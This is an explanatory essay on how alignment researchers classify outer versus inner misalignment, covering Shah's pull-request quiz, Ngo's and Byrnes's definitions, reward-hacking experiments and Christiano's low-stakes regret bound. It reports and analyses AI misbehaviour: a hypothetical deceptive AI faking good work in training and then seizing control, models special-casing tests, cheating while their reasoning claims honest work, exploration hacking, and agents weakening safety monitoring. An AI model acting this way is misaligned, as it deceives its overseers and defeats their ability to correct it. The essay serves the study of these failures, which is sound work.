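In January 2023, Shah described a quiz he had given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first scenario, engineers train an AI to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers merge the useful ones, and the AI gets a reward for each merge. The programmers never make a mistake during training. After deployment, the AI builds farms where it forces humans to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

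The second scenario is the same, except that the AI noticed it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms. Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all of them called the second inner misalignment. But the second scenario only adds detail to the first, so if the second is clearly inner misalignment, the first must be either inner or ambiguous.

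One commenter defended the inconsistent answers as judgments of probability, because the first scenario on its own seemed more likely to result from a bad objective. Shah doubted this explained the results, and said people had changed their minds quickly once they discussed the question. He suspected they had answered "outer" if the description mentioned only the training process and "inner" if it mentioned the AI's thinking.

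Comparing objectives doesn't settle what kind of failure the farms are. They are an inner failure if the objective is how well a pull request implements the requested feature, and an outer failure if it is the probability that a programmer clicks "merge". The two objectives agree on all the training data, so choosing between them means deciding what reward the programmers *would have* given in a situation that never came up.

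Shah proposed asking instead whether the feedback on the actual training data was good, but the answer depends on what "good feedback" means. If it means rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, both scenarios are inner misalignment. If it means rewarding good outputs *chosen for good reasons*, the first scenario is ambiguous and the second is outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded work that the AI did in order to deceive them. This second definition makes deception an outer failure, whereas Hubinger always classes it as inner.

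Shah concluded that researchers should stop trying to sort arbitrary failures into outer and inner, though he thought a few cases were clear. He recommended using the distinction to structure a plan. Engineers would decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations where the AI would act badly and fix its behavior in them. Even then, he preferred to talk about feedback quality and the data distribution rather than use the terms "outer" and "inner".

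### Sorting failures by cause

In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Ngo had tried to rescue the classification. He considered a policy that earns high reward in training and then misbehaves competently in a new environment. The failure is outer if the original reward function would give the misbehavior high reward, and inner if it would give it low reward. He noted that this test works only when the environments are similar or the reward function is very general. Under a large shift, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function to the new environment, as with the pull requests.

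Ngo's refinement was to ask what caused the misbehavior. The policy isn't trained in the new environment, so the cause must lie in the rewards it received during training and in its inductive biases, the tendencies that determine how it generalizes. Ngo suggested measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehavior. It is an outer alignment failure if correcting a few data points would be enough, and an inner alignment failure if strong inductive biases would produce the misbehavior under almost any rewards.

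The lava failure then seems to be inner in both versions. None of the rewards on the training maps was wrong, and the obvious remedy is to add maps with lava. The pull-request failure is probably inner too, since the programmers made no mistakes to correct. Shah thought looking for the main cause was a general improvement but hard to make precise, because failures often have no single root cause. Ngo also accepted that the boundary between inner and outer failures would move as methods improve. If engineers learn to reward a network's internal activations as well as its actions, they could prevent more failures by changing the rewards, so more failures would count as outer. He considered this an advantage, because it turns obscure problems into ones people can see how to fix.

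Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended a simpler distinction for systems whose reward depends only on outward behavior. Outer misalignment is when the AI does the wrong thing and gets rewarded, or does the right thing and gets punished. Inner misalignment is when it does the right thing for the wrong reasons and gets rewarded, or does the wrong thing for the right reasons and gets punished. Byrnes classed both pull-request scenarios as inner misalignment, because the AI was never rewarded during training for behavior the programmers didn't want.

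This tells engineers when to stop adjusting the reward. If it already matches the behavior they want, replacing it with another reward based on behavior can only make things worse, so they have to change something else, such as the training environment. But Byrnes also thought that rewarding behavior alone was almost certainly a terrible plan. He said the terms "outer" and "inner" stop being meaningful once the reward also depends on the AI's thoughts. Shah replied that they could still be meaningful if good feedback included good reasons. He objected that most real failures are mixtures of the two, and nobody can say how many pieces of bad feedback make a failure outer.

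### Training on correct answers

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), tested whether a model could learn to cheat from examples that contain no cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing code that treated the wrong case specially, which the researchers counted as a hack. When they told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, it hacked 28% of the time.

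To keep only honest solutions, the researchers then sampled ten answers per problem, filtered out any remaining hacks, and inspected the results by hand, removing two or three hacks that an automatic judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They trained the model to imitate these, including the reasoning, but removed the instruction that encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more than before. When they trained it on the same examples with the instruction left in, it hacked less.

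The model's written reasoning probably explains this. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, a test expected 10 as the largest of three numbers, but the largest was 30. The model considered returning the first number to satisfy the test, then wrote a correct function. Training without the instruction seems to have taught the model to think about passing tests unprompted. The same data raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in.

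This result fits Shah's definition poorly if good feedback only means rewarding good outputs. All the final answers were good and the new problems came from the same source, so there is little distributional shift to explain the failure. One commenter argued, however, that the filtering was itself a shift, because the researchers removed hacks in training but not in testing. If good feedback also requires good reasons, some of the examples were bad and the failure is at least partly outer. Under Byrnes's version, the failure is inner. It would also be inner under Hubinger's, because a perfect imitator of the examples would never hack.

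Ngo's test could classify this failure as outer or inner. One of the researchers predicted that halving the number of examples that mention tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. If that prediction is right, a modest correction to the training data would prevent much of the misbehavior, which would suggest an outer failure. The experiment covers only one kind of coding task, and the researchers thought this mechanism was almost certainly not why leading models hacked their rewards at the time.

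### Training on rewarded cheating

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that models trained on coding tasks they learned to cheat on also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They rewarded the models for passing tests on difficult programming problems and left three ways to cheat, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests ran. In one version, the models first learned about the cheats from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents and got no hints during reinforcement learning.

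Both Olmo models learned to cheat in this version, while the two GPT-OSS models did not. Across several tests for misalignment, the two runs of the smaller model, Olmo-7B, gave misaligned responses 12.8% and 10.0% of the time, and the two runs of Olmo-32B did so 6.3% and 5.7% of the time. Most of the increase came from one test, "Frame Colleague", where the highest rate was 65%.

The reward was wrong on the training data, so Shah and Hubinger would both call it outer misaligned. It is harder to say whether framing a colleague is an outer or an inner failure, because the reward function scores programs and has no obvious value for a conversation about a colleague. This is a problem for Hubinger's definition and Ngo's first one, which both require the reward to apply to situations outside training.

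Ngo's test by cause works better here because the researchers also trained models in the same way with the cheats disabled, which comes close to correcting the rewards and seeing whether the misbehavior goes away. Olmo-32B was significantly more misaligned when trained with the cheats than without them, so this looks like an outer alignment failure. The difference was less clear for Olmo-7B because the model trained without cheats had also become slightly more misaligned. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with hints in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, learned to cheat but became significantly *less* misaligned.

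The study also found a problem with feedback that rewards a model for having good reasons. In some runs, the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With a high penalty, Olmo-32B more often cheated while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A grader who relied on that reasoning would have mistaken the cheating for honest work and rewarded it.

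## Does assuming low stakes give a cleaner definition?

In 2021, Christiano described his work as finding a good objective, which he roughly equated with outer alignment. He wasn't sure this goal was meaningful on its own, so he proposed studying it under the assumption that the situation is *low-stakes*. In a low-stakes situation, no small group of the AI's decisions matters much, and what counts is its average behavior over a long period. Engineers can then keep retraining the AI on the decisions it actually faces.

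Suppose, in the example of the robot that heads for lava, that losing a few robots doesn't matter. When lava first appears in deployment, engineers add those runs to the training data. If the reward for entering lava is −100, the robot soon learns to avoid it, and only a few robots are lost to the distributional shift. If the reward is +100, retraining further entrenches the behavior. The engineers don't have to foresee lava, but the objective has to give the right reward for entering it once it appears.

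The assumption is strong. It requires that all the world's AI systems together cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources from humans. It also excludes even rare disasters. On AXRP, Christiano described a system that works well except that, once in every quadrillion decisions, it starts killing all the humans. Its average performance would look excellent, and the failure would probably never show up in training.

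### Christiano's reasons for the assumption

Christiano wanted a problem precise enough that researchers could tell whether a proposed solution worked, and he thought a vaguer goal could have misled him. For example, if he had assumed that models generalize correctly whenever the objective is good, he might have overlooked how they generalize from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't. Or he might have assumed that models try to get a low training loss and relied on rewarding them for very long-term predictions, an approach he considered basically a dead end.

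The low-stakes problem is also no harder than the whole alignment problem, so anyone who gets stuck on it would have gotten stuck on the whole problem too. Christiano expected solving it to help with the rest, because he thought a good objective would probably require "knowing what the model knows", which would also help engineers catch a model that is waiting for a chance to betray them.

The rest of the problem is preventing catastrophes that a few decisions could cause. The informal notes *low vs high stakes alignment* describe a version in which a resource-intensive detector can recognize catastrophes, and the AI has to get a high reward without causing one in the real world. This version isn't strictly harder than the low-stakes problem, because it leaves out harm that builds up over many small steps.

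Such harm can still be very serious. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If humans can't understand what the AI is doing, the situation could deteriorate one piece at a time. An objective that rewards whatever looks good to people would reinforce each piece, and retraining wouldn't help.

### The regret bound

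Christiano's formal version uses four quantities:

- *T* is the number of decisions the AI makes.
- *U*ₜ(*y*) is the expected utility if the AI outputs *y* at decision *t* and then behaves as an aligned model would at every later decision.
- *ρ* is a bound on how much *U*ₜ can differ between two possible outputs at any one decision.
- *k* is the retraining delay. Engineers have time to train the AI on all the data up to decision *t* before it makes decision *t* + *k*.

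The goal is a total utility within O(*ρk*√*T*) of what an aligned model would achieve, where O means "up to a constant factor". This gap, called the AI's *regret*, grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average regret per decision shrinks over time.

The AI can lose at most *ρ* on each decision, so it can lose at most *ρT* in total. Ignoring constants, the bound is *k*/√*T* of that maximum. With *ρ* = 1, *k* = 10 and *T* = 1,000,000, the bound is 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, or 1% of the maximum loss. With *k* = 1,000, the bound is 1,000,000, which equals the maximum loss and so guarantees nothing.

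The delay is measured in decisions rather than days, so the bound is weak for systems that make decisions frequently. An AI that makes a million decisions a day and is retrained daily has *k* = 1,000,000. The bound is informative only once *T* exceeds *k*², which would take a million days.

Better bounds exist for well-behaved losses. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, give bounds in which the cost of delay grows with the square root of the total delay. If every decision has the same delay *k*, the total delay is *kT*, so this cost is about *ρ*√(*kT*):

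| Delay *k* | Decisions *T* | Christiano's bound, *ρk*√*T* | Square-root bound, *ρ*√(*kT*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1% of maximum loss | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 100,000,000 | 10% | 0.3% |

Under the square-root bound, the busy AI's regret would fall to about 10% of the maximum after 100 days.

*low vs high stakes alignment* considers whether a situation is low-stakes if a catastrophe happens only once 100 preconditions are all met, none of them harmful on its own. Because *U*ₜ assumes aligned behavior from the next decision onward, the first 99 steps don't lower *U*ₜ, since an aligned model would stop there. The last step then accounts for the whole loss, so *ρ* is huge and the situation is high-stakes, even though the AI had to act 100 times. In Christiano's scenario of gradual decline, by contrast, each step must do a little damage that an aligned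 successor couldn't undo.

Both *U*ₜ and the goal refer to an aligned model without defining one, so the low-stakes setting can't replace a definition such as intent alignment. It specifies how close the AI must come to an aligned model, and under what conditions.

### Why a good objective would be enough

Christiano argued that engineers who could compute *U*ₜ exactly would meet the goal just by training on it. The argument turns the total regret into a sum of losses on single decisions. Let *y*ₜ be the AI's actual output at decision *t*, and let *a*ₜ be what an aligned model would output in the same situation. With three decisions, an aligned model achieves *U*₁(*a*₁) and the AI achieves *U*₃(*y*₃), so:

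> regret = *U*₁(*a*₁) − *U*₃(*y*₃)

Outputting *y*₁ and then being aligned is the same as outputting *y*₁, then *a*₂, and then being aligned. So, on average over any randomness, *U*₁(*y*₁) = *U*₂(*a*₂), and likewise *U*₂(*y*₂) = *U*₃(*a*₃). The intermediate terms below therefore cancel in pairs:

> regret = (*U*₁(*a*₁) − *U*₁(*y*₁)) + (*U*₂(*a*₂) − *U*₂(*y*₂)) + (*U*₃(*a*₃) − *U*₃(*y*₃))

For example, suppose an aligned model would achieve a total utility of 100. The AI's first decision lowers the achievable total to 98, the second leaves it unchanged, and the third lowers it to 93. The regret is 100 − 93 = 7, which is the sum of the losses from the three decisions, 2 + 0 + 5. Christiano's post defines regret as actual minus aligned utility, which would give −7, but the sum it then uses has the signs shown here.

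The same cancellation works for any number of decisions. Each term compares two outputs in a situation the AI actually faced, so training can reduce it directly. This makes the problem one of online learning, which Orabona's textbook (2019) covers. An online learner has to make each prediction before it gets feedback, and the data can come from any source, even an adversary. Its regret is its total loss minus that of some comparison model. A bound on this regret holds even if the inputs keep changing, which is why distributional shift does so little harm in the low-stakes setting.

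The standard bound for stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model a little after each batch of data, requires a convex loss, which means that averaging the settings of two models never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. The bound also requires a fixed comparison model, but Christiano's aligned model changes as the AI becomes more capable. He thought similar methods could handle a changing comparison, and he would also accept a comparison with the single most competent aligned model at the end of training.

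### Neural networks

The proof doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. Christiano offered a heuristic argument instead. If gradient descent fails to find the best model, that hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method also has to come with an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. He thought this was basically what the regret bound needs, and said the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with his argument.

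A commenter doubted that the best learnable model was the right comparison. If people don't deploy the AI, they will presumably do the work themselves or use some other system, either of which could do better than any model this training process can find. The AI could then have small regret relative to the best learnable model and still do worse than the alternative.

*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound for fully connected neural networks whose loss is convex in the network's output. The theorem requires extremely wide layers. If the networks must be able to fit any labels on *n* distinct inputs, the required width grows with at least the 36th power of *n*. For ten inputs, that is 10³⁶ units per layer before counting the other factors. The result shows that the loss doesn't have to be convex in the network's settings,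 but it doesn't cover any network that engineers could build.

### Assumptions about the world and about the AI

Shah liked the low-stakes assumption as a way to ignore distributional shift for now, but at first he didn't think it was especially clean. He suggested that researchers could just as well assume the AI is trying to optimize the true reward function.

Christiano replied that this assumption was unclear, because a reward function learned from examples may extend to new inputs in several reasonable ways. Shah had in mind a reward function that assigns a value to every possible state of an environment cleanly separated from the AI, so that there is only one correct way to extend it. Christiano asked what form those states would take and how anyone would write such a function down. Shah pointed out that assuming low stakes also rules out most of the problems that arise because the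 AI is part of the world it acts on, such as tampering with its own reward.

To avoid defining "trying", Shah offered a version close to Hubinger's, in which every optimal policy for the reward has to be aligned. Christiano was "quite scared of assuming optimality", because the assumption hides how much data and computation training needs. A researcher could propose a debate with an arbitrarily large tree of arguments, or one against random opponents who occasionally find a good rebuttal. Both would work under perfect optimization, but no real training process could run them.

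Christiano's main defense was that low stakes is a fact about the problem engineers face, not about their solution. On AXRP, he compared assuming that an AI will adopt its training objective to using a "magical ingredient". Researchers who use it will drift toward designs that rely mostly on it. They have less room to exploit an assumption about the environment, because if their algorithm creates high stakes of its own, the assumption no longer holds and they have to deal with the consequences. He admitted that this defense was imperfect, because *U*ₜ depends partly on the training procedure.

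Shah was persuaded, and revised his published opinion to say that an assumption about the environment is harder to exploit unfairly. He still had a different reason for liking the setting: the reward only has to be good enough on the examples the agent trains on. This is close to his definition of outer alignment, except that the training data now includes what the AI encounters in use.

### Errors that retraining can't remove

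Nobody can compute *U*ₜ exactly, partly because the best decision may depend on facts that people only learn years later. Christiano therefore lowered the target to doing as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what is known at the time.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) suggests a bound on losses under an imperfect objective, O(*ρk*√*T* + *ρε*′*T*), where *T* is the number of decisions and *ε*′ is the fraction of cases in which the trained system still makes mistakes. With *ρ* = 1, *k* = 10 and *ε*′ = 1%, both terms equal 10,000 after a million decisions. After 100 million, the first has grown to 100,000 and the second to 1,000,000. More retraining makes distributional shift relatively unimportant, but the losses from a flawed objective keep growing in proportion to the number of decisions.

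One commenter argued that the low-stakes setting removes less of the generalization problem than it appears to. The model never has to generalize to very unfamiliar inputs, but someone has to provide correct feedback on every new kind of input, so the training signal still has to generalize that far. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) offers a way to study this problem. It treats the intended objective as a family of proxies, each with its own loss function, examples and acceptable level of loss, and analyzes how many of them a learner must see to do well on the others. The answer depends on assumptions about how the observed and unobserved proxies are related, and those assumptions still have to be justified.

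Retraining might also fail to change the AI. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo expected very capable systems to keep learning during deployment. He thought their goals might change easily in response to feedback, which would let engineers quickly train away misbehavior, or might be robust. For example, a penalized AI might learn only that humans catch this kind of misbehavior. Similarly, people often keep the desire to survive despite a great deal of negative reinforcement.

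Ngo used Christiano's idea to define an *online* outer alignment failure. It occurs in a low-stakes setting where better feedback during deployment could have changed the AI's goals fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. Whether 1,000 training steps, for example, is fast enough depends on how quickly the AI could do serious damage. Ngo usually preferred to ask how robust an AI's goals are, because judging the stakes means predicting the AI's effects on the whole world.

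His second possibility shows a limit of Christiano's defense. The delay *k* measures how soon engineers can train on a decision, not how many corrections it takes to change the AI's behavior. The regret bound assumes that corrections change the behavior at a certain rate, which for neural networks is an assumption about the AI, not the environment.

### A safety case that relies on low stakes

The UK AI Security Institute has used the low-stakes assumption to sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The forum version, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, summarizes the plan as using debate to solve outer alignment, then online training to solve inner alignment well enough for low-stakes contexts.

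In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for AI research. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center. They use debates to evaluate every answer and action, and they retrain the model every *k* steps with the reward function they used before deployment. They use a paper only if it passes several further debates.

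The plan tolerates some errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that debate training gets the error rate down to *ε*′ and retraining keeps it below a slightly higher limit, *ε*. They also assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and argue that sabotaging the research would take at least *Z* bad actions. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and *ε* is 0.1%. The model would make about 10 errors at most, which is acceptable if *Z* is 50. Resetting the data center is meant to stop errors from adding up across runs.

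This measure of the stakes differs from Christiano's. A catastrophe with 100 preconditions could count as low-stakes here, with *Z* = 100, as long as the debates show that each step is bad. If every step looks harmless, the limit on errors does not protect against the catastrophe.

The sketch also needs evidence that the model isn't *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding high-reward strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Nobody knows how to get such evidence reliably. One commenter argued that finding a fully general solution would involve most of the difficulty of alignment, because it would mean getting an AI to reveal anything it knows that people could verify.

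Human feedback is another weak point, because systematic mistakes won't average out over training as random ones should. A commenter on the forum version worried that debates would confront human judges with questions unlike any they had considered, which would take slow philosophical thought to answer carefully. One of the researchers broadly agreed, and hoped to design debates that report uncertainty when the questions become too unfamiliar.

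In the same discussion, one of the sketch's writers called the low-stakes claim the weakest part of the sketch. The model might persuade staff to abandon the safeguards, or interfere with its own retraining. Buhl and colleagues say the claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, not just to justify deploying it.

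### Whether the low-stakes problem is solved

A later commenter on Christiano's post thought existing techniques were good enough to solve low-stakes alignment, though they had no formal proof, and concluded that outer alignment was mostly solved under Christiano's definition. As support, the commenter noted that risk scenarios now rely more on deceptive AIs that change the world abruptly.

That shift reflects what researchers worry about and doesn't show that the low-stakes problem is solved. The claim is plausible for work that people can check, such as sorting mail, where feedback is easy to get and retraining is routine. It is much less plausible for work that people can't evaluate, which worried Christiano in his scenario of gradual decline. Buhl and colleagues addressed this kind of work in a setting they had designed to be low-stakes, and concluded that their argument was "not strong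 with current techniques."

Even a complete solution would apply only where the assumption holds. Shah pointed out in 2023 that low stakes can't be used to classify real failures, because stakes are a property of the environment and the real world is always high-stakes. The 2026 incidents with AI agents fit the assumption poorly. That October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened the safety monitoring that engineers need to notice and correct bad behavior. The assumption also doesn't help classify the AI that forces people to merge useless pull requests, because an AI that can take control of people is already outside the low-stakes setting.
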